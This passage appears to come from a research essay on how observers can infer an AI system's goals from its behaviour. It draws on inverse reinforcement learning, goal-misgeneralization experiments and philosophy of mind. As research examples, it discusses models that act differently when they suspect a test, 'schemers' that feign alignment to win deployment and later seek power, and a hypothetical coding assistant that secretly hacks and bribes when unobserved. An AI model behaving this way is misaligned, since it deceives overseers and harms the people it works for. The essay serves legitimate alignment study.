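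One remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from those of real use. Another remedy, which Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, is to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. They point out that Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and that OpenAI found its models suspected a simulation in 0.76 per cent of real work inside the company. A model that disregards harm only when it thinks nothing is real will sometimes mistake real people for simulated ones.

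## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers may be unable to tell what a system's goal is even if it never suspects a test and they know exactly what it would do in every situation in some fixed family of shifts. This is because several goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout the family. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, is the field that has studied this problem most closely. How many goals fit the behaviour depends mostly on how competent the observer assumes the agent to be.

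### Rewards that fit one corridor

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent behaves optimally and describes every reward function that would make its policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy then does equally well.

The other possibilities are easy to work out for a corridor with three squares. At each step a mouse moves one square or stays put, and it receives a reward of r₁, r₂ or r₃ depending on its square. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. The mouse always walks to square 3 and stays there. This is optimal if and only if

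r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1 r₂ + 0.9 r₃.

The second condition makes it worth leaving square 1 and passing through square 2 to reach square 3. Rewards of (0, 0, 1) meet both conditions, but so do (0.8, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 1). Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for functions that are zero in most places. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the preference for zeros is mild, this method gives (0, 0, 1). That is a sensible guess, but the mouse's behaviour fits (0.8, 0, 1) equally well.

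### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons an observer can't identify the reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way we write rewards down. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so it doesn't matter that no experiment can tell them apart. They also include constant rewards in this category, since an agent that cares about nothing may happen to behave like one that cares about something.

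Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. An experimenter can reduce it by choosing a shift that distinguishes them, such as adding a wall between squares 2 and 3.

| Rewards for squares 1, 2 and 3 | Open corridor | Wall between squares 2 and 3, mouse on square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | goes to square 3 | no prediction |
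| 0.8, 0, 1 | goes to square 3 | goes to square 1 |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | goes to square 3 | stays on square 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

If the experimenter can rebuild the environment in any way, a few experiments are enough to estimate the mouse's rewards closely. Suppose the true rewards for squares 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0 and 1. The experimenter first connects the squares in pairs and lets the mouse choose, which shows that square 3 is the best and square 2 the worst. The mouse is then put on square 1, where it can stay or jump through a trapdoor that leads permanently to square 2 with probability α and to square 3 otherwise. The mouse refuses when α is 50 or 25 per cent and jumps when it is 12.5 or 18.75 per cent, so square 1 must be worth between 0.75 and about 0.81, and each further test halves that range.

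Amin and Singh's method runs such tests on many squares at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. For 1,000 squares and a precision of 0.001, about 30 experiments would be enough. Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. For such cases, they propose choosing each maze to maximize the share of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out.

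### Mistakes that look like goals

All of this assumes that the mouse behaves optimally in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the reward function and always giving the same policy. So if the planner could be anything, behaviour rules out no reward function.

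Each of the following pairs makes the mouse in the open corridor walk to square 3 and stay there.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| chooses the best plan | 1 on square 3, 0 elsewhere |
| chooses the worst plan | −1 on square 3, 0 elsewhere |
| walks to square 3 whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| makes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the mouse actually makes, 0 for any other |
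| makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the mouse actually makes, 0 for any other |

Extra mazes don't help distinguish the first two rows. In every maze, a mouse that hates square 3 and always chooses the worst plan behaves exactly like one that likes square 3 and always chooses the best plan, because the two reversals cancel out.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Suppose a person's whole policy takes at least 1,000 bits to write down. No pair that produces this policy can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because running the planner on the reward function recovers the policy. The pair in the third row needs only a few bits more than the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible, as are the pairs in the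 last two rows. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very few bits, so the reversed pair is always about as simple.

A description of the person that other people would accept is probably longer than 1,000 bits, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The description would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. But the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it, so even if the acceptable description were the shortest, simplicity would hardly favour it over its opposite.

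They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply. People often agree about which of their neighbours' actions are irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The schema for consistent pursuit has such assumptions built in. The limit on regret excludes the hypothesis that the mouse hates square 3, and the requirement that a random policy do worse excludes the reward of zero. Restricting the class of goals, which the vacuity problem already made necessary, excludes rewards for the mouse's own moves.

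These assumptions suit a competent system better than one with consistent biases. Someone who wants to quit smoking but never manages to has very little regret on the goal of smoking across situations, so smoking would count as their goal under the schema.

Assuming that an agent makes a particular kind of mistake can also be enough to narrow down its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch take this approach in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents with entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for keeping actions random. Such an agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more by it, so an observer can infer from its mistakes how strong its preferences are. But the observer has to know beforehand that the agent makes mistakes in this way.

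### Perfect scores in training

Developers choose the goal and reward the system for pursuing it, so they are in a better position than an outside observer. Friedl and colleagues ask whether that is enough. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the cheese is always on square 3 during training, the corridor is ambiguous between getting the cheese and reaching square 3. The goals diverge substantially if, under some shift, every optimal policy for one is very bad for the other. This happens when the cheese moves to square 1.

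Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may then return an agent with the wrong goal if the method does not favour some of the agents that are optimal in training over others. They idealize an agent as a policy oracle and construct one that is optimal in training but has the wrong goal.

1. Take a mouse that follows the best policy for reaching square 3 in every situation, including those outside training.
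2. In training, every policy that is best for reaching square 3 is also best for getting the cheese, so this mouse gets a perfect score.
3. The method is indifferent between mice with perfect scores, so it may return this one.
4. When the cheese moves to square 1, the mouse walks to square 3 as competently as ever and gets nothing.

The proof uses only one half of the definition of ambiguity, which is that every policy that reaches square 3 also gets the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this condition to define a level that cannot count against the proxy. The proof doesn't need the other half, that every policy that gets the cheese also reaches square 3.

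The lemma gives no probability for step 3, and real training methods favour some of the tied agents over others, as the extra copies of the dish information in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments showed. The lemma does show that a perfect training score alone never guarantees that an agent has the intended goal. Developers must either train in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour or know which of the tied agents their method favours.

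Because of the lemma, even perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest system. If a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, for example, reporting the truth and predicting the verdict may differ only on flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. But if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, only predicting the verdict fits the feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent will then predict the engineer, so slightly wrong feedback can be worse than feedback that fits both goals.

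### What an observer can rule out

Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, because it may have learned any of several models of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can still predict under three main assumptions. The first is that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The second is that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The third is that the observer can see the agent's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them, and the utility it is maximizing.

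Suppose that an intervention will set some variable to the value z, that the agent must choose between decisions A and B, and that the outcome is either success or failure. If the agent learns nothing else before deciding, its own estimate of how much better A is than B must be at least

P_A(z and success) − P_B(z and success) − (1 − P_B(z)),

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities observed in training after each decision. In some training cases the variable already had the value z, and there the intervention changes nothing, so the agent's model must agree with the observed results. In the other cases nobody has seen what happens once the variable is forced to z. The bound assumes the worst for A, which is that A always fails in those cases and B always succeeds. If the result is still positive, the agent will not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is the best possible,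 because otherwise some model that fits every observation would favour B.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a particular blood pressure, and treatment A cures all of them while treatment B cures half. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The lower bound on A's advantage in cure rate is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out that the system will choose B, even though B did worse on the training patients with that blood pressure. The system may believe that B works very well for the other 60 per cent once they take the drug. If a share s of the training patients had that blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the bound would be 1.5s − 1, and the observer could rule out B if s were above two thirds.

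Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bound. Allowing its beliefs to be slightly wrong loosens it. In the example, the bound moves from −0.4 to −0.55 if the beliefs can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between probability distributions. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

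The third assumption matters most here, since a test of consistent pursuit is supposed to find the goal. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a system that has learned its own notion of health in place of the measured one. If nothing connects the two notions, the system's observed behaviour puts no limit on what it will do. If the system counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the measured standard, the bound for A over B becomes 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64.

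But a bound of this form can never be positive, so this assumption alone will never rule out a treatment. It allows the system to count most sick patients as healthy too. Suppose we also assume that the system counts at most 10 per cent of sick patients as healthy, and that 90 per cent of patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Then the bound is 0.81 − 0.495 − 0.1, or about 0.2, which rules out B. Observers can therefore make predictions about a system with a proxy goal, but only if they know from some other source how closely the proxy follows the intended goal.

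### Coins until a certain date

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if someone first examines it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds that people first examine after that date. Similarly, an agent that has always gone for coins may have the goal "coins" or the goal "coins until a certain date, then doors".

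Amin and Singh's experimenter does not face this difficulty, because in their model a reward depends only on the square the mouse is on. One could add the date to the description of each square, but the experimenter would then have to observe the mouse after the relevant date, or convince it that the date had passed. Even with unlimited freedom to rebuild mazes, the experimenter can distinguish only goals that can be described in terms of the model's states.

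Whether "coins" is the simpler goal depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, as Goodman argued about "green" and "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it) would need to mention a date to define "green". Armstrong and Mindermann face the same problem with program length. The lengths of the shortest programs in two computer languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and no definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted. For trained systems, the goals that matter are those the training method produces easily, and these may not be the ones humans consider simple. Brown and Young's agents, for instance, mostly gave more weight to an object's shape than its colour.

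Even with an agreed language, simplicity penalizes such goals less as a group than individually. Suppose the prior probability of a goal halves with every bit needed to state it. Choosing one day out of the next 1,024 takes 10 bits, so specifying the date makes each goal 1,024 times less probable. But there are 1,024 such goals, one for each day, so the date does not reduce their combined probability. Only the extra words "until" and "then doors" reduce it. Each day on which the agent still goes for coins rules out just one of these goals.

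A sudden switch can also come from a simple goal. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects its developers to retrain it if they find out about this goal, has a reason to collect coins until nobody can stop it. Its goal doesn't include a date, though an observer might describe its behaviour as "coins until a certain date, then paperclips", which sounds contrived.

### How a system was trained

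The mouse that aims for square 3 and the mouse that aims for the cheese do equally well at the training task, but training may not be equally likely to produce them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, describes a way to predict a system's motives that is roughly like Bayesian inference. One first asks how strongly training would reinforce a motive because of the behaviour it produces, and then how likely that motive was to arise in the first place.

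The essay's example is a program that learns to write code by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motive would earn the highest reward:

- The program wants reward itself, or wants developers to keep using it.
- It has some long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and seeks reward so that developers will deploy it, which will help it pursue that goal later. The essay calls such systems "schemers".
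- It has a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the model that scores it.

A follow-up from May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all three produce the same behaviour in training but could behave very differently afterwards. The schemer would try to gain power when it had the chance, whereas the bundle of narrow motives would be unlikely to produce competent strategies of a kind that never came up in training.

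The motive that the developers intended may not even be among those that earn the highest score in training. If one of the tests is faulty, training favours a program that aims to pass tests over one that aims to write correct code, because the second will fail the faulty test. Predictable errors in the engineer's verdicts similarly favour a system that imitates the engineer.

Several considerations could favour one motive over another that fits the same behaviour. A single general motive probably takes up fewer of the network's parameters than a bundle of special ones, which counts against the bundle. A great many long-term goals are possible, and all of them would make a schemer, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the current task, and training may favour systems that skip this step. Today's models also remain close to what they learned from imitating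 human text before reinforcement learning began. Many never try certain ways of cheating on their tasks, so training can't reinforce that cheating. This may help the intended motive survive even though it doesn't earn the most reward. The essay doesn't quantify any of these considerations, so it supports a list of possible motives better than a conclusion about which one a model has.

Experiments can distinguish some of these goals. Developers can credibly offer a program high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A program that pursues reward will accept, even if it predicts that the developers will then try to train this tendency away. A program that pursues continued deployment will refuse. But a program with the intended motive will also refuse, so the offer doesn't distinguish it from a schemer that puts deployment ahead of a single reward.

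Knowing how a system was trained is also less useful if its motives depend on accidents during training. A program that developers catch and penalize for a trick early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would later have worked. The follow-up essay adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on AI systems' motives. It also expects motives to change during use as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. Researchers could then infer less about a system from its training history the longer the system had been in use.

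## Choosing which shifts count

An observer can use knowledge of a system's training and assumptions about its competence to help choose among goals that fit its behavior equally well across a family of distribution shifts. But someone has to choose the family first, and a different choice can lead to a different goal for the same system.

### Adding shifts removes goals

The schema requires low regret in every situation in the family, so if the class of goals and the tolerance stay fixed, adding situations can remove candidate goals but never add any.

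If the family contains only the training situations, almost any goal that recommends the trained behaviour fits. Adding shifts rules out some of these goals, but if every possible shift is included, almost no goal fits, even for people. Someone who wants to win a game of chess will play badly with a high fever and will leave the board if the building catches fire. Adding exceptions to her goal, such as "win unless there is a fire", doesn't solve the problem, because the list would never end, and a goal that included every exception would amount to a list of what she does in each situation. Only goals that restate the system's own policy are sure to fit under every shift, and the class of admissible goals has to exclude them.

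The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin once the coin had moved, illustrates the range in between. The first row of the table covers only the training levels, and each later row adds one kind of level. The "right-hand end" means the furthest right the agent can reach.

| Levels in the family | "Get the coin" | "Stay at the end wall" | "Reach the right-hand end" | "Keep moving right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
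| Training levels, with the coin beside the end wall | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Also levels with the coin elsewhere | fails | fits | fits | fits |
| Also levels with an end wall that the agent can walk through | fails | fails | fits | fits |
| Also levels where the way to the end first leads left (hypothetical) | fails | fails | fits only if the agent goes left | fits only if it does not |

Langosco and colleagues recorded 114 occasions on which the agent reached a wall that it could walk through, and it went through every time. If it stopped at one wall in forty on average, the chance of its going through all 114 would be about 6 per cent. Strictly, though, this rules out only the goal of staying at the wall. An agent that wanted only to touch the wall would have done so on its way through, and could then have done anything. It would be an odd coincidence if such an agent always went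 on to the right, but the recorded behaviour still has low regret on touching the wall, so it doesn't rule out that goal.

The number of shifts matters much less than their kind. A researcher could change the scenery, enemies and obstacles in a million levels, but as long as the coin stayed at the end, "get the coin" would fit the agent's behavior in all of them, even if the agent was only trying to reach the end.

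### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 runs where it did not have to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Reach yellow things" therefore remains a candidate goal after this shift if the tolerance allows a miss about one time in nine, while "reach diagonal lines" does not. "Reach yellow diagonal lines", which describes the training task exactly, cannot be tested here because these mazes contain no such line.

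Some shifts rule out every candidate goal. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck and no longer had low regret on visiting spheres, following its partner or any other goal of interest. If the family of shifts included this one, the agent would count as having no goal, but only because the shift had stopped it from using its abilities.

A natural remedy is to count only shifts that leave a system's perception and abilities intact, which excludes the upside-down view and the chess player's fever. Applying this rule requires knowing what the system perceives, and the gem experiment shows how easy that is to get wrong. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agent sees a much smaller version of the picture that people see, 64 pixels wide instead of 512. Shrinking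 the picture erased the line in about half of the mazes they sampled and the gem in about a fifth, so in many runs the agent may have had no choice to make between them.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built small mazes with redrawn objects that the agent could see. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still went for the gem.

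They explain that a computer stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones. An agent that looks only at the green values can't tell a green line from a yellow one. Chance determines which values an agent learns to rely on, so identical training can produce agents with different preferences.

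The explanation is incomplete. Among another 100 agents, the choice between a green and a red line accounted for just over half of the variation in how strongly each agent preferred the gem to the red line. Agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one of the three colours against a black background, still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

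An agent that uses only the green values could be pursuing yellow lines with poor colour vision, or pursuing anything that looks green and seeing it perfectly. If the first description is right, the green line misleads the agent's senses, so the rule excludes it as an unfair test. If the second is right, the test is fair and reveals a wrong goal. The rule doesn't determine which description is right, because whether the agent perceives its surroundings correctly depends on what it is looking for.

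### What the frog is after

Philosophers of mind have argued about the same difficulty using a frog, which catches flies by darting out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. They ask what the signal in the frog's visual system represents, and some of their answers depend on the conditions in which the behaviour evolved. This suggests another rule for choosing shifts, which would count only conditions like those that selected the behaviour. For a frog this means ponds and not laboratories, and for a trained program it means the training distribution.

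According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Jerry Fodor objected that the history of selection does not settle the answer. Suppose that the flies near the frog's pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful to the frog's ancestors, so their history favours neither description.

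Ruth Millikan looks at how snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive. Snapping fed them only when they caught food, so on her view the signal means that food is present. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. Nothing in the frog's eye or brain detects nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected the visual system for responding to it. For Neander, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. Manolo Martínez proposes that the signal is about the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which is roughly flies.

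These accounts disagree about when the frog makes a mistake.

| What the signal means | Defended by | A healthy frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past | A brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Millikan | mistake | mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | correct | mistake |
| A fly | Martínez | mistake | mistake |

Fred Dretske raised a similar problem about ocean bacteria that cannot live with oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen that kills them. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free places, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that selection alone didn't settle which function the magnets have. In 1986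 he proposed that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of cues would describe what it is tracking. Critics dispute whether requiring this kind of plasticity solves the problem, and it seems to exclude innate perception. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to deal with this kind of indeterminacy, and philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

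For the CoinRun agent, the selection rule gives the first row of the table of levels, where all four goals fit. Choosing among them takes an extra principle such as Millikan's or Neander's. By Millikan's reasoning, the agent's goal would be the coin, since touching the coin earned the reward that shaped the agent, and running past it would be a mistake. This is a sensible standard for judging that the agent has gone wrong, but it predicts that the agent will turn back for a moved coin, which it generally doesn't. Under Neander's approach, we would look for the features of the screen the network responds to, which seems more likely to predict what the agent does next.

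Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show the same failure in an evolved animal. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and they enjoy seeing it so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If we judge by what selection favoured, the kimu climb to avoid the snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. Price, who defends Millikan's view, replies that wanting to avoid the snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. It may be a better reason, but attributing it to the kimu would not help anyone predict where they would go.

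The rule also gives no answer for a system without a history. Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him, known as Swampman. Swampman's dispositions have no history of selection, so he wants nothing under this rule, even though Davidson's friends could predict his behavior as well as they could predict Davidson's. Some defenders of selection theories accept that Swampman has no mental states with content, and argue that our intuitions about such an unrealistic case mislead us.

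Nicholas Shea combines consistent pursuit with history. In his theory, a system that represents things usually produces an outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and external conditions. Selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilized the outcome. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't do so robustly, but one that also responds to light just barely does. Shea makes robustness relative to the range of inputs and conditions, so his theory leaves open which family of shifts to use.

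### Likely situations and important ones

Engineers might prefer to ask how a system behaves in the conditions where people will actually use it. This is often the practical question, and there are far fewer likely conditions than possible ones, but listing them is harder than it seems. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It could have learned either to book restaurants or to arrange meetings wherever Alice prefers. A sensible list of likely conditions made then might not have included a pandemic, so the rule would not have excluded either goal. In their story, the system keeps recommending restaurants after Alice asks for a video call, and falsely reassures her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

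Some conditions always stay the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues' examples include the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap clean water in rich countries. They add that in a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one of these conditions might cause a few systems to fail, and these failures might change the conditions for the others. Which conditions were likely would then depend partly on what the systems were pursuing, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

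Another option is to count every shift but weight each by its probability. A system would then have a goal if its average regret was small, and rare accidents such as fires would not disqualify the chess player. With averaging, however, adding situations can now restore a goal. Suppose the CoinRun agent always gets a coin at the end of a level and always misses a coin that has moved, with a regret of 1 for each miss. If 10 per cent of levels have a moved coin, its average regret is 0.1, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. If someone adds enough ordinary levels to bring that share down to 4 per cent, its average regret falls to 0.04, and it counts as pursuing the coin.

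Rare situations can also be the most revealing. Many parents would run into a burning house to save their child, and this is part of what we mean by how much they care, but very few will ever have to. An average over likely situations would be nearly the same for these parents as for parents who would stay outside.

The same problem arises with a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. When the assistant is confident that nobody will notice, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. If such opportunities came once in 10,000 situations, the average regret on the intended goal would be at most 0.0001, and by that measure the assistant would easily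 pass as a helpful programmer.

One could weight each shift by how much is at stake as well as by its probability. The parent's one terrible decision and the assistant's rare opportunities would then count. But someone has to decide what is at stake and for whom, so the weights would depend on what the person asking cares about.

The family could contain whatever shifts the questioner needs to make predictions about, but this rule makes it too easy to count as having a goal. It works well when questioners know what they need. A frog keeper who feeds pellets and an ecologist who studies ponds, for example, would use different families, each suited to its purpose. But suppose a swindler spends a week in a hotel, pays his bill and is polite to everyone, and is there to rob another guest next month. The receptionist needs to predict only whether he will pay and behave himself, so under this rule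 he has the goal "be a considerate guest". He still wants to rob the other guest, even though the receptionist has no interest in predicting what he does next month.

Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, opposes a similar idea about mental content, that what a thought is about depends partly on the purposes of whoever describes it. She doubts that this position is stable, arguing that when challenged it risks turning into one of the views it was meant to replace, such as that content is a natural fact or that content does not exist. A parallel argument applies to goals. If attributing a goal to a system is useful because of a regularity in the system's behaviour, the questioner's purposes determine which regularity to look for but do not create it.

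### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, hold that goal attribution is relative in a stronger sense. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that any measurement of it depends on a set of choices that they call a reference frame. An agent, on the definition they adopt, has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions requires a choice:

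- *Boundary.* A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. One could likewise draw the boundary of a neural network around all of its layers or only the last few.
- *Source of action.* Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables someone puts into it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate these from meaningful goals.
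- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different actions for different observations, which counts as adapting if any change of output does. It does not count if adapting means changing the policy.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment affects which shifts are allowed. In the gem experiment, software shrinks the picture before the network receives it. If this software is part of the agent, the agent fails to see the red line in some mazes. If it is part of the environment, the agent sees correctly, and those mazes have no line. The rule about leaving perception intact excludes those mazes in the first case and allows them in the second.

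Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point, or frame, "whose choice is arbitrary". Their argument shows that a system's inputs and outputs don't fix the frame, but not that all frames are equally good, so it supports the dependence better than the arbitrariness. They ask which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible one. They also call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

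Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by asking how finely to describe a goal. They ask, for example, whether the mouse would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it, and what it would do if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. Any goal that consists of several conditions has a more specific version with one more condition, and the same behaviour may fit both, as with winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

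Many of these questions are about shifts. Swapping one piece of cheese for another tests whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any piece. If each of ten conditions might or might not be part of the goal, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate goals. But if the goal requires every condition it includes, ten shifts are enough to identify it, each removing one condition to see whether the mouse still goes for the cheese. More complicated goals, such as one that requires either freshness or olives, need more tests. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can list every condition that might matter, so an observer can conclude that the mouse wants cheese whatever its brand, age or position, but not that its goal has no other conditions.

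Finding the goal inside the system would avoid the choice of shifts, but a simple attempt at this failed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that different networks realize the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognize it. The result is weak evidence about goals in general, because raw weights are hard to classify. Just reordering a network's units can make its list of weights look very different, even though the network is the same. Research on internal activity has had more success. For example, changes to a few channels redirected the maze-solving network.

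Their second reason for doubting that the goal is wholly inside the agent is that it may depend on the surroundings. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The agent that learned to find a yellow line is a real example. The question of whether it seeks the line or the colour arises only in environments where the two are separate.

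Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, so they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents. This avoids having to name a goal, but someone still has to decide what to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that useful simulations would have to anticipate how people will use AI agents, and the designers of Alice's scheduler faced the same difficulty.

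### Patterns worth betting on

Dennett's account of patterns in *Real Patterns* (1991) allows observers to choose what to look for without inventing what they find. He argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with nine stray dots, a much shorter description gives the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits per exception. If half of the dots don't match the bars, describing the bars no longer shortens the description, and there is no pattern of bars in the picture.

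The same calculation applies to the gem experiment, where listing which of two objects the agent chose in 102 runs takes 102 bits. Given the description "it goes for the gem, except 11 per cent of the time", an efficient code needs only about 51 bits for the list. In the rankings that Brown and Young found, 24 scores for each agent summarized its choices between 276 pairs of objects. Those choices were orderly whether or not an observer described them with scores.

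Two observers may still find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects few. If they bet on what comes next and allow for their errors, both can get rich, so both patterns are real. He extends this to two interpretations of a woman called Ella that attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Each interpretation predicts correctly on some occasions when the other fails, and each observer treats the failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct, even if they disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself.

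He does not think this makes all interpretations equally good. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. A sailor off the coast of Maine can choose any map, but will do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points to a difficulty with such accounts. Data exhibit many patterns, and we need some way to tell which are evidence of anything in the world. For goals, part of the answer is to look at new data. Dennett describes each of his pictures as a window on a much larger set of data, and a pattern that shortens the description of one window may be absent from the next. In the training levels, "goes to the coin" and "keeps moving right" compress the CoinRun agent's record equally well, but only "keeps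 moving right" still compresses it when the record includes levels with moved coins. Whether a goal compresses the behaviour in a given window is a matter of fact, but Dennett's definition doesn't determine which window to use.

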